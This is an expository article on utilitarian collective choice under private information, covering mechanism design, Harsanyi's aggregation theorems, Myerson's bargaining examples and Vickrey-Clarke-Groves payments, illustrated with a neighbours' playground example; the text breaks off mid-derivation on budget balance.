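# Utilitarian collective choice with private information: what bargaining and voting rules can and cannot achieve

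## What is the problem of choosing well when preferences are private?

Utilitarian collective choice means picking the outcome with the largest total utility for a group, where a person's utility is a number for how much the outcome is worth to them. This takes only simple arithmetic when everyone's utilities are public, but usually each person alone knows how much they care and can often gain by misstating it. Mechanism design is the field of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested people will bring about a chosen goal. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960 and added its central idea, incentive compatibility, in 1972. He shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

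Three neighbours are deciding whether to put a playground on a lot they share. One values it at +5. The other two prefer a quiet lot and value the playground at −2 each. The total is +1, so by the utilitarian standard they should build it. A majority vote rejects it two to one, because every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Asking each neighbour for a number and adding up the answers works if everyone is honest, but either opponent can stop the project by saying −4 instead of −2, which brings the total to −1. The supporter, expecting this, says +20. The opponents then have reason to say −30, and soon the numbers show only which side each neighbour is on.

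Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe the same two failures for public projects in general. Under majority rule nobody gains by misreporting, but the majority can reject a project that greatly benefits a few people because it slightly harms many. Adding up people's reported benefits and harms avoids this but gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Economists suspected that people would misreport long before they had the tools to analyse the problem. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for the Nobel prize, quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 conjecture that people would give "false signals" about their interest in a collective activity.

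### Types, odds and utilities

A person's type is what they privately know about their own preferences. For each neighbour, it is a single number, the value they place on the playground. Neighbours do not know each other's values, but theorists usually assume that they know how likely each value is. Suppose everyone, including whoever designs the rule, knows that each neighbour's value is equally likely to be +5, +2, −2 or −5. This shared probability distribution is called a common prior.

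The standard model adds two simplifying assumptions, together called independent private values. Independence means that a neighbour can't infer anything about the other two neighbours' numbers from her own. Private values means that the playground's value to her depends only on her own type. That would fail if, say, one neighbour had a surveyor's report showing that the lot floods, because the others would revise their values after reading it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) makes the same assumptions about a buyer and a seller, but with a continuous range of values instead of four.

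It is a strong assumption that people know how likely each type is. *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* (Čopič, 2017) drops it and assumes only that people know which types are possible.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility gives the numbers a meaning based on choices among lotteries. Suppose a neighbour ranks a playground first, a flower bed second and a bare lot last, with the playground worth 10 to her and the bare lot 0. If she is indifferent between the flower bed for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the playground (with the bare lot otherwise), the flower bed is worth 7 to her. For someone with the same ranking who is indifferent at a 20 per cent chance, it is worth 2. The two differ in the intensity of their preferences, meaning how much they prefer one outcome to another.

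This method needs a third outcome for comparison. If the only outcomes are a playground and a bare lot, everyone prefers the lottery with the better chance of their favourite, so their choices show which outcome they prefer but not how strongly. The zero and the unit of each person's utility scale are also arbitrary, so adding up different people's utilities requires deciding how much weight to give each scale.

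Money is the most convenient yardstick. Write *d* = 1 if the neighbours build and *d* = 0 if they do not, and let *t* be the money a neighbour receives, negative if she pays. Her utility is quasilinear if it equals

*v* × *d* + *t*,

where *v* is her value. In Osborne and Rubinstein's reading, a neighbour with *v* = +5 would pay up to 5 to have the playground, and one with *v* = −2 would pay up to 2 to prevent it. The formula contains a real assumption, that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, and to each person however much they already have. In return it makes payments neutral. Money that passes from one neighbour to another drops out of the total, and the best decision is the one with the largest sum of values.

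### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system of communication in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A show of hands, sealed bids and haggling all fit this definition. There are so many possible mechanisms that searching for the best one looks hopeless.

The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each person's only message is a report of their type. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, such that nobody expects to gain by changing only their own. The principle holds that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest and the outcomes are the same.

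In an equilibrium of any mechanism, a person of type θ sends some message *m*(θ). Suppose that each person instead reports a type to a trustworthy mediator, who sends the message that type would have sent. Reporting a false type θ′ then has the same effect as sending *m*(θ′) in the original mechanism. A person of type θ could already have sent that message and, in equilibrium, would not have gained by it, so nobody gains by lying to the mediator. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes this as the observation that no one can gain by lying to himself.

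Suppose the three neighbours build the playground if their reports, each limited to between −5 and +5, add up to more than zero. A neighbour with value +2 who expects the other two to report honestly gets the playground with probability 10/16 if she reports +2 and 13/16 if she reports +5. So she reports +5, and by symmetry a neighbour with value −2 reports −5. When all three report +5 or −5, the sum is positive exactly when at least two of them are in favour, and nobody gains by going back to a moderate report. The rule was meant to measure intensity, but in this equilibrium it works as a majority vote, so the equivalent honest direct mechanism is majority rule.

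Allan Gibbard formulated a first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists, including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979), independently extended it to people who act on probabilistic beliefs about each other. It is used mainly to prove impossibility results, because if no honest direct mechanism achieves a goal, no institution achieves it in equilibrium. But as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, a mechanism with an honest equilibrium may have other equilibria, some much worse, and the principle doesn't determine which one people will play.

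### The constraints on a rule

Four conditions come up repeatedly. To state them, suppose a neighbour reports *r* and the other two report the pair *x*. Let *d*(*r*, *x*) be the decision and *t*(*r*, *x*) the money she receives.

**Strategy-proofness** requires honesty to be best whatever the others report. For every true value *v*, every false report *r* and every *x*,

*v* × *d*(*v*, *x*) + *t*(*v*, *x*) ≥ *v* × *d*(*r*, *x*) + *t*(*r*, *x*).

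Majority rule without payments satisfies this condition. If a neighbour who wants the playground reports that she doesn't, she either changes nothing or loses a playground she would have had. She needs no beliefs about the others to see this, so the condition does not depend on the common prior.

**Incentive compatibility** requires the same inequality to hold only on average over the types the other two might have, assuming they report honestly. (Hurwicz's original notion was the stricter one, but the term now usually means this weaker, Bayesian version.) Adding up reports fails even the weaker condition, because someone with value +2 has an expected utility of 2 × 10/16 = 1.25 from reporting honestly and 2 × 13/16, or about 1.63, from reporting +5.

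**The participation constraint** requires that nobody who knows her own type expects to lose by taking part. For the neighbours, staying out means no playground and no payment, which is worth 0. Majority rule violates the constraint because a neighbour who opposes the playground is outvoted with probability 1/4, when the other two both favour it. She therefore expects −0.5 from the vote if her value is −2, and −1.25 if it is −5. The constraint applies only to expectations, so in Myerson and Satterthwaite, for instance, a trader who knows his own valuation must not expect a loss, but he may still lose with some partners.

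**Budget balance** requires the participants' payments to sum to zero, with no outside subsidy and no money discarded. With values +5, −2 and −2, the neighbours could build the playground and have the supporter pay 4.5, split equally between the two opponents. Compared with leaving the lot empty, the supporter would gain 0.5 and each opponent 0.25. But the neighbours can set these payments only if they know the values, and a neighbour who is compensated for whatever harm she reports has an incentive to exaggerate it.

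Never building and never paying meets all four of these conditions but forgoes every gain from building. The difficulty is to meet them while also making a good decision.

### Before, between and after

Whether a rule is good for someone depends on what they know when they judge it. Ex ante, the neighbours do not know even their own types. At the interim stage, each knows her own type but only the probabilities of the others' types. Ex post, everyone knows all the types. The table compares majority rule with the utilitarian rule, under which the neighbours build whenever the sum of their true values is positive. The comparison assumes that there are no payments and, for now, that everyone reports honestly under both rules.

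| Own value | Chance of a playground, majority rule | Expected utility | Chance of a playground, utilitarian rule | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 3/4 | 3.75 | 13/16 | 4.06 |
| +2 | 3/4 | 1.50 | 10/16 | 1.25 |
| −2 | 1/4 | −0.50 | 6/16 | −0.75 |
| −5 | 1/4 | −1.25 | 3/16 | −0.94 |

Ex ante, each neighbour averages over the four rows and gets 0.875 from majority rule and about 0.906 from the utilitarian rule, so all three prefer the utilitarian rule. At the interim stage they may disagree, because those who care a lot still prefer the utilitarian rule while those who care little prefer majority rule. Ex post, with values +5, −2 and −2, the supporter prefers the utilitarian rule and the two opponents prefer majority rule.

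Economists call a rule Pareto efficient if no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and whether a rule is efficient also depends on the date. Without money, majority rule is always efficient ex post, because any change to its decision hurts the majority. It is not efficient ex ante, as the averages show. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains the difference using weights on people's utilities. Ex post efficiency requires that some set of positive weights support the decision in each situation, and the weights can differ between situations. Ex ante efficiency requires the same weights to work in every situation. For weights to justify rejecting the playground when one neighbour is at +5 and the others are at −2, five times her weight must not exceed twice the sum of the other two weights. Any of the three might be the lone supporter,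 so the same weights must satisfy three such conditions. Adding the conditions gives 5*W* ≤ 4*W*, where *W* is the sum of the weights, which is impossible if the weights are positive.

Whether the neighbours can agree on a rule also depends on when they choose it. Before they know their types, all three would accept majority voting, which gives each an expected value of 0.875, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Once they know their types, a neighbour with a negative value would refuse. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies the limits of contracting, focusing on this interaction between private information and the timing of commitment.

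### First-best and second-best

The first-best is the best outcome a group could reach if types were public. For the neighbours without payments, this is the 0.906 each that the utilitarian rule would give, but they cannot simply adopt that rule because a neighbour at +2 would report +5. The second-best is the best outcome that respects incentive compatibility and any other constraints that apply. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) made this distinction systematic in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, comparing six concepts of efficiency that differ in the stage at which people assess their welfare and in whether they account for incentive constraints. A rule is incentive efficient if it is efficient among the incentive-compatible rules.

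An example from Myerson's Nobel lecture shows how far the two benchmarks can differ. A seller has an object worth either 0 or 80 dollars to him, and either 20 or 100 dollars to the only possible buyer. Each person's two values are equally likely, and the seller's value is independent of the buyer's. Both can gain from trade unless the object is worth 80 dollars to the seller and 20 to the buyer. If they traded in every other case, their combined gain would average 35 dollars.

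Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and sets the price halfway between them. A seller with value 0 expects to gain 30 dollars if he reports it honestly. He lies and claims 80 dollars because, although he then sells only to the eager buyer, the price is 90 dollars and his expected gain rises to 45 dollars.

Myerson's remedy is to make the lie risky. Call a trader strong if he can accept few prices (a seller at 80, a buyer at 20) and weak otherwise. Two weak traders always trade, at 50. When one is weak and the other strong, they trade only with probability *q*, at a price that leaves the weak one a profit of *y*. A weak trader is then honest if

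0.5*qy* + 0.5 × 50 ≥ 0.5*q*(100 − *y*), or equivalently *q* ≤ 25/(50 − *y*).

A strong trader takes part only if *y* is at most 20, so the highest possible *q* is 5/6, at *y* = 20. The mediator then calls off one in six of the worthwhile trades between a weak and a strong trader, and the average joint gain is 33.3 dollars instead of 35. Calling off these trades is wasteful ex post, but no incentive-compatible plan that both traders would accept gives both a higher expected profit ex ante.

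The plan is incentive compatible but not strategy-proof. A weak seller who learned that the buyer was also weak would expect 5/6 × 80, or about 67 dollars, from claiming to be strong, against 50 from honesty. The plan is also not the only reasonable second-best. It gives strong traders nothing, whereas a plan with *y* = 0 and *q* = 1/2 would give them an expected 5 dollars and reduce weak traders' expected gain from 33.3 to 25. Both plans are incentive efficient at the interim stage, because no incentive-compatible alternative is better for every type of both traders, but the plan with *q* = 5/6 gives the larger total.

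There is some disagreement about whether incentive efficiency makes sense ex post. According to Čopič, Holmstrom and Myerson set the notion aside because no incentive problem is left once all types are public, so the ordinary standard of efficiency should apply. Čopič replies that a rule under which people would have lied was never available, whatever everybody learns later. The reply seems right for comparing rules, as opposed to judging a single outcome after the fact.

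### Bargaining and voting

Which constraints apply depends on the setting. In bargaining, the parties can usually exchange money, and either side can walk away. A mediator can use the price to reward honesty, but must leave every type willing to participate and has no outside funds. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on the limits of trade applies to this setting. Voting usually involves no payments between citizens, and the losing side has to accept the result. A voting rule therefore does not have to meet the participation constraint, which majority rule would fail, but it lacks the most direct way to penalize exaggerated reports. Public projects often fall in between, as when a town can tax its residents and none of them can opt out.

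## Why measure a collective choice by the sum of utilities?

Adding up utilities is one way to judge a decision. The neighbours could instead protect whoever would end up worst off, or equalise their gains, and these standards can favour different uses of the lot. The best-known defence of the sum comes from John Harsanyi, an economist and game theorist. Later arguments about efficiency and the timing of decisions rely less on ethics and reach similar conclusions.

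### Harsanyi's two theorems

If a poor person favours a policy that helps the poor, nobody can tell whether she is being fair or selfish. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, developed a remedy he had sketched two years earlier, which is to let her choose without knowing who she will be. This impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming each of the *n* members of society, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she follows expected utility theory, she values a policy *x* at

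*W*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × (*U*₁(*x*) + … + *U*ₙ(*x*)).

When the neighbours' values are +5, −2 and −2, she has a one-third chance of gaining 5 and a two-thirds chance of losing 2. Her expected gain is 1/3, so she builds the playground.

Harsanyi's other result, the social aggregation theorem, needs no such act of imagination. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) states the theorem for a society in which each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An observer who ranks lotteries for the whole society also satisfies these axioms and respects the Pareto principle, preferring any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, and being indifferent when everyone is. These premises imply that the observer ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights.

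Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Take two people and let each one's utility run from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best. Write *W*(*a*, *b*) for the social value of an outcome worth *a* to one and *b* to the other, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives (*a*, *b*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (*a*, 0) on heads and (0, *b*) on tails. Each person has the same half chance of the same thing either way, so the observer must be indifferent. Since the observer maximises expected value,

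½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*).

By the definition of utility, the first person is indifferent between *a* for certain and a lottery that gives 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise. If the other person stays at 0, the observer must also be indifferent, so *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to *b*, so *W*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *w*₁ = *W*(1, 0) and *w*₂ = *W*(0, 1).

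The proof assumes that any outcome for one person can go together with any outcome for the other. Mathematicians have proved the theorem without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. The premises also don't make the weights equal, so Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

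The additive form does not require a premise as strong as expected utility theory. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) mainly assume that one prospect is better than another if it is better in every state of the world, or if it gives everyone a better distribution of outcomes. With at least three people and some technical conditions, they derive a sum, although each person's utility may first be transformed by some increasing function.

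The assumption that people share the same probabilities matters more. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, an observer who maximizes expected utility generally cannot respect all their unanimous preferences. People may agree on a gamble only because each expects to win it. Assuming a common prior avoids this problem.

### Efficient rules maximise a weighted sum

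Someone who rejects Harsanyi's ethics may still want a rule that no other rule improves on for everybody. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) prove in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* that any such rule maximizes a weighted sum of utilities.

Represent each rule by a point that lists every person's expected utility from it. If one rule gives two people (0.2, 0.8) and another gives (0.8, 0.2), tossing a coin between them gives (0.5, 0.5). The attainable points therefore form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. An ex ante efficient rule lies on the outer edge, and a standard theorem guarantees that some flat surface (for two people, a line) touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. The slope of this surface supplies weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, for which the rule maximises

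λ₁E[*u*₁] + … + λₙE[*u*ₙ].

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the rule must choose the option with the largest weighted sum of utilities for almost every combination of types.

Conversely, if a rule maximises a weighted sum of utilities, no other rule is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Such a rule would also have to maximise the sum. But Kikuchi and Koriyama assume that utilities vary continuously, so two options tie with probability zero, and all rules that maximise the same weighted sum give each person the same expected utility.

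The set of achievable expected utilities remains convex when rules must give people an incentive to report honestly. If honesty is best under each of two rules, it is also best when a coin toss decides between them after everyone has reported. Second-best rules therefore also maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, but over the smaller set that the incentive constraints allow.

Without the assumption about ties, maximising a weighted sum can select an inefficient point. Suppose two people can attain any pair of utilities between 0 and 1. If only the first person has a positive weight, (1, 0) maximises the weighted sum, even though (1, 1) is better for the second person and no worse for the first. Requiring positive weights for everyone excludes such cases, but it can also exclude efficient points. If the attainable pairs are those with *u*₁² + *u*₂² ≤ 1, then (1, 0) is efficient, but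 with any positive weight on the second person, a nearby point on the arc has a higher weighted sum. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact condition. A point is efficient if and only if it survives a finite series of rounds of the following kind. Each round keeps only the points that maximise a weighted sum among those left from the previous round, and the last round gives everyone a positive weight.

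Efficiency alone does not determine the weights. A dictator's favourite rule is efficient, with all the weight on the dictator. Even more weights are possible at the interim stage, when each person knows only their own type. Holmstrom and Myerson showed that the weights corresponding to efficiency at this stage may depend on a person's type as well as their identity. A neighbour at +5 and the same neighbour at +2 then count as different people, since neither has a reason to accept a loss for the other's sake.

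Majority rule, for example, is interim efficient even though it is not ex ante efficient. Suppose a unit of utility counts 2/5 as much when it goes to a neighbour whose value is +5 or −5 as when it goes to one whose value is +2 or −2. Every weighted value is then +2 or −2, so the option with more supporters, which majority rule picks, has the larger weighted sum.

The same freedom explains why Myerson's two trading plans are both incentive efficient. The plan with *q* = 5/6 has the larger weighted sum when a strong trader's dollar counts for less than 5/3 of a weak trader's, and the plan with *q* = 1/2 has the larger sum when a strong trader's dollar counts for more than that. *Utilitarian Representation of Interim Efficient Mechanisms Given Continuum Types* (Zheng, 2020) extends this description of interim efficiency to a continuous range of types when people can make payments.

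### Deciding early or late

Two neighbours share a plot of land and know that next summer is equally likely to be dry or wet. One grows plants that do well in dry summers, and the other grows plants that do well in wet ones. The table gives each neighbour's utility.

| Use of the lot | Dry summer | Wet summer | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split it | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Give it to the one whose plants do well | 6 and 1 | 1 and 6 | 3.5 and 3.5 |

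An egalitarian rule maximises the utility of the worse-off neighbour. If the neighbours decide in spring, the rule is applied to expected utilities and gives the lot to whoever will use it best. If they wait until summer, it splits the lot, because splitting gives the worse-off neighbour 2 instead of 1. Waiting therefore lowers each neighbour's expected utility by 1.5. The utilitarian rule gives the lot to the best user at both dates, because this produces a total utility of 7, compared with 4 from splitting.

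Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a pair of theorems about this contrast. Let *F*(*S*) be the utilities a group chooses from an attainable set *S*, and suppose a fair coin toss will determine whether the group faces *S* or *T*. Deciding after the toss gives expected utilities of ½*F*(*S*) + ½*F*(*T*). Deciding before it gives *F*(½*S* + ½*T*), where ½*S* + ½*T* is the set of expected utilities from all plans that cover both cases. If the two must be equal for all attainable sets and every probability, and the choice must be Pareto optimal, then the rule must be utilitarian. The largest expected total from a plan for both cases is the average of the largest totals in each, so a utilitarian group expects the same total whether it decides before or after the toss.

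Myerson also tried a weaker condition, that nobody should expect to lose from deciding early. He combined it with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the group's choice stay the same when options it would not have chosen are removed. Only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy all three conditions. Egalitarian rules satisfy the weaker condition because the average of two equal divisions is also an equal division, and a group that decides early can do at least as well as that average.

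An egalitarian could therefore accept that timing matters and always decide early, but would find it hard to keep to the decision. Once the summer turns out dry, the neighbour left with 1 can appeal to the same egalitarian principle and ask to split the lot after all.

Klaus Nehring extended the argument to private information in 2004. According to de Clippel's *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (2010), Nehring looked for a ranking that follows unanimous interim preferences and agrees with utilitarian comparisons that hold whatever the types turn out to be. Such a ranking exists only if people's beliefs come from a common prior, and it is then the ex ante sum of utilities. De Clippel found that, for most priors, no consistent ranking meets both requirements if the utilitarian comparisons are replaced with any that always favour transfers from the better-off to the worse-off.

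### Money, utility and similar voters

These arguments concern utility, and willingness to pay can be a poor measure of it. Suppose the neighbour who would pay 5 for the playground is rich, and the two who would each pay 2 to prevent it are poor, so that a unit of money gives them twice as much utility. The money values sum to +1, but the utilities sum to 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. The two sums no longer conflict if the rich neighbour compensates the other two. The sum of money values shows whether such compensation is possible, but it is a weaker argument for building if nobody pays.

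Some economists would leave redistribution from rich to poor to the tax system. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) gives conditions under which a government that sets its income tax well should leave markets for goods undistorted. The conditions are that people's tastes do not affect how much they value extra income or how much weight the government gives them, and that tastes are statistically independent of earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, interventions such as price controls or in-kind transfers can help.

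*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) considers choices where payments are inappropriate, such as those between spouses or voters. It measures strength of preference by von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and reveals it by exposing people to risk. But two types whose utilities differ only in their zero point and unit will choose the same lotteries, so no rule can treat them differently based on their choices. Börgers and Postl point out that rescaling a type's utility has the same effect on the ex ante sum as changing that type's probability.

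Voting theorists often avoid comparisons between people by assuming symmetry. If the neighbours' types all come from the same distribution and the rule treats them all alike, everyone has the same expected utility and the total is three times that number. The rule with the larger total is then the one each neighbour would choose for herself. Even if one neighbour felt everything ten times as strongly, she would compare 8.75 with 9.06 instead of 0.875 with 0.906 and still choose the same rule. The argument also covers rules that treat neighbours differently, because assigning the roles by lot gives everyone the average of the original expected utilities.

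Even with symmetry, each neighbour must still compare her own possible types, and judge that winning at +5 matters two and a half times as much as winning at +2. When people differ in advance, we must also compare utilities between them. In Kim and Azrieli (2014), *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, the best incentive-compatible voting rule for two options weights people by how much they expect to gain when their favourite wins.

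### Objections to the sum

Amartya Sen questioned whether Harsanyi's utility numbers measure what a utilitarian wants to add up. They represent people's choices among lotteries, and well-being might be a different quantity. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Giving two people 5 units of well-being each yields total utility of 4.47, while giving one of them all 10 yields 3.16. Maximising total utility then gives priority to the worse-off, which a utilitarian about well-being would not do. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, a utilitarian needs the further claim that utility rises linearly with well-being. Some philosophers define amounts of well-being so that this is true. Sen's objection is serious for Harsanyi's ethics but barely affects the efficiency argument, which concerns only what people would choose under uncertainty.

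John Rawls rejected the equal probabilities in the impartial-observer argument, and any use of probability to represent such deep ignorance. He favoured maximin, which judges a society by its worst-off members. His objection has less force in the playground problem, where the probability of each type is known. Applying maximin to types there would allow the playground only when nobody objects. Each neighbour's expected utility would then be about 0.44, compared with 0.906 under the utilitarian rule.

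Another objection is that the sum of utilities ignores whether people have fair chances. Peter Diamond (1967) compared giving a benefit to one of two people for certain with tossing a coin for it. The expected sum is the same, but only the coin toss gives the other person what Diamond called a "fair shake". Harsanyi answered that each had already had an equal chance of being born as the lucky one. Few people who lose a job because of favoritism would find this consoling. A voting rule that ignores voters' names addresses Diamond's concern more directly, at least among people with the same distribution of types.

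Equal chances can still produce unequal results. Gustafsson and colleagues discuss an example from Myerson with two prospects. In the first, two people both get 1 or both get 0, and in the second, exactly one of them gets 1. Each person has a half chance of getting 1 in either prospect, so their premises for a fixed population require indifference, though they acknowledge that many egalitarians would prefer the first. Such a preference for equality can conflict with what everyone affected prefers, as an example from Mongin and Pivato shows. One prospect gives two people 9 and 81, and another gives them 25 and 64, with each person equally likely to get the larger number. Both people prefer the first because they expect 45 from it and 44.5 from the second, but an egalitarian who adds up the square roots prefers the second.

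The choice of scale is harder to settle. Harsanyi's weights change whenever somebody rescales a person's utility. One popular convention, relative utilitarianism, sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. With only two options, this turns the utilitarian rule into majority rule, because a neighbour at +5 and one at +2 both get a utility of 1 for the option they prefer. Harsanyi held that anyone who makes consistent and impartial social judgments is already acting as if they compared people's utilities. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, goes further and defends such comparisons as meaningful, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit. This gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, which some would call unfair.

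### Other standards for bargaining

A buyer and a seller know which side they are on and can walk away, so they may care more about how they divide the gains than about the total. In 1950 John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two parties' gains relative to no agreement. Doubling one party's utility scale doubles the product for every possible agreement and leaves the choice unchanged, so the two parties' utilities need no common scale. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten adapted this to private information in 1972 by multiplying the expected gains of all types, each raised to the power of its probability. Myerson (1979) maximised this product over incentive-compatible mechanisms.

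Myerson's example with a seller at 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer at 20 or 100 shows how much the standard matters. Suppose the mediator can now order payments even between traders who do not trade. A weak trader who claims to be strong trades with probability *q*/2, and each such trade is worth 80 dollars more to him than to a truly strong trader. He will therefore be honest only if his expected profit from honesty exceeds a strong trader's by at least 40*q*. The two profits add up to the average joint gain of 25 + 10*q*, so when the incentive constraint binds, a weak trader gets 12.5 + 25*q* and a strong one gets 12.5 − 15*q*.

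| Standard | *q* | Weak trader | Strong trader | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 5/6 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Product of types' gains | 1/6 | 16.7 | 10 | 26.7 |
| Equal gains for all types | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

Equalising the gains means calling off every trade between a weak and a strong trader, and making the weak one pay the strong one 25 dollars. This outcome corresponds to de Clippel's proposed solution, which maximises the expected gain of the worst-off type, then of the next worst-off, and so on.

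De Clippel also proved that there is exactly one way to rescale the types' utilities so that a single mechanism meets both of the other standards, equalising the rescaled utilities and maximising their ex ante sum. That mechanism also maximises the product. In the example, the rescaling multiplies a strong trader's profit by 5/3. His 10 dollars then count as 16.7, the same as a weak trader's profit, and no other plan has a larger weighted total.

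Egalitarian bargaining loses one of its main attractions under private information. When everyone's values are public and money can change hands, splitting the largest total gain equally is efficient, and nobody loses when new options become available. De Clippel showed that with private information, no solution can guarantee both incentive efficiency and that nobody loses from new options.

A trader's proposals can also reveal his private information. A seller who insists on a plan that favors sellers at 80 suggests that he is one of them, while a seller who asks for something else may reveal that he is weak. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984), Myerson therefore looked for plans that a trader could propose whatever his type. Such a plan is a compromise between the trader's own possible types as well as with the other side. Myerson's neutral bargaining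 solution adjusts each type's utility for how tempted other types are to imitate it, and coincides with Nash's solution when there is no private information.

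## Can payments make people reveal how much they care?

Adding up the neighbours' reports fails because each neighbour can exaggerate without paying for it. With the right payments, each does best to tell the truth. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) found strategy-proof rules that always reach the utilitarian decision, provided that utility is quasilinear. William Vickrey had used the same basic idea in a 1961 paper on auctions, so economists call these rules Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists generally believed before 1970 that no group could provide public goods efficiently, because people would not reveal what they were willing to pay.

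### Paying for the harm to others

In Clarke's version, each neighbour reports a value, and they build the playground if the reports add up to more than zero. If the other two would have decided differently without her, a neighbour pays what they lose by the change, according to their own reports. With values +5, −2 and −2, the payments are as follows.

| Neighbour's value | Total of the other two | Their decision without her | Decision with her | Her payment |
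|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −4 | Don't build | Build | 4 |
| −2 | +3 | Build | Build | 0 |
| −2 | +3 | Build | Build | 0 |

The supporter pays 4 for a playground worth 5 to her. If it were worth only 3 to her, she could still get it by reporting +5, but she would pay 4 and lose 1.

In a single-object auction, the same principle makes the highest bidder pay the second-highest bid, because the runner-up would have won if the highest bidder had not taken part.

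The proof that honesty is always best takes a few lines. Let *v* be a neighbour's true value and *X* the total of the other two reports. Without her, the other two would build only if *X* is positive, which is worth max(*X*, 0) to them. With her, they get *X* × *d*, where *d* = 1 if the neighbours build and 0 if they do not. She pays the difference, so her utility is

*v* × *d* − [max(*X*, 0) − *X* × *d*] = (*v* + *X*) × *d* − max(*X*, 0).

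Her report doesn't change max(*X*, 0), so it affects her payoff only through *d*. She wants to build exactly when *v* + *X* is positive, and an honest report produces that decision. This is true for any *X*, even if the other two are lying.

### The money has to leave

The neighbours would like to share the supporter's payment of 4. If they split it equally, each gets 1.33. An opponent can now report −2.9 instead of −2. The total is still positive, so they build anyway, but the supporter's payment rises to 4.9 and the opponent's share to 1.63. Sharing the money gives people a reason to lie again, so it has to go to someone outside the group.

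The payments can exceed the gain from the better decision. Building the playground adds 1 to the neighbours' total utility, but after the payment they are together 3 worse off than with an empty lot. If the four possible values are again equally likely, a neighbour pays 0.31 on average. The payments lower her expected utility under the utilitarian rule from 0.906 to 0.594, below the 0.875 she gets from majority rule without payments.

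Groves's original scheme has the opposite problem, because it can require outside money. If the neighbours build, each receives the sum of the other two reports, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. The supporter again pays 4, but each opponent receives 3, so an outsider has to contribute the remaining 2.

Perhaps some cleverer payments would balance the budget. To rule this out, we first need to know which payments make a rule strategy-proof. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that only Groves's class of mechanisms combines this property with efficient decisions. In the playground problem, these are the mechanisms in which a neighbour receives

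*t* = *X* × *d* − *h*,

where *h* is any charge that depends only on the other two reports. Clarke's version sets *h* = max(*X*, 0).

To see why, we can hold the other two reports fixed. All of a neighbour's reports that lead to the same decision must bring her the same payment, or she would always send the one that pays best. So there are only two possible payments, one for building and one for not building. The decision switches when her value is −*X*, and at that point she must be indifferent. Building must therefore bring her exactly *X* more in money than not building. With any other difference, a neighbour whose value was close enough to −*X* would lie.

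This argument works only if some possible values are close to −*X*. Holmstrom (1979) showed that Groves's payments remain the only ones that work when the possible preferences form a smoothly connected set, such as all values between −5 and +5, but that other payments may work if the set has gaps. The four-value example has such gaps, so the supporter's payment could be anything from 2 to 5, since a neighbour at +5 would still pay it and one at +2 would not want to.

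Now let two neighbours have values *a* and *b*, each anywhere between −5 and +5. The first receives *b* × *d* − *h*₁(*b*) and the second receives *a* × *d* − *h*₂(*a*). For these to sum to zero, the charges must satisfy

*h*₁(*b*) + *h*₂(*a*) = max(*a* + *b*, 0).

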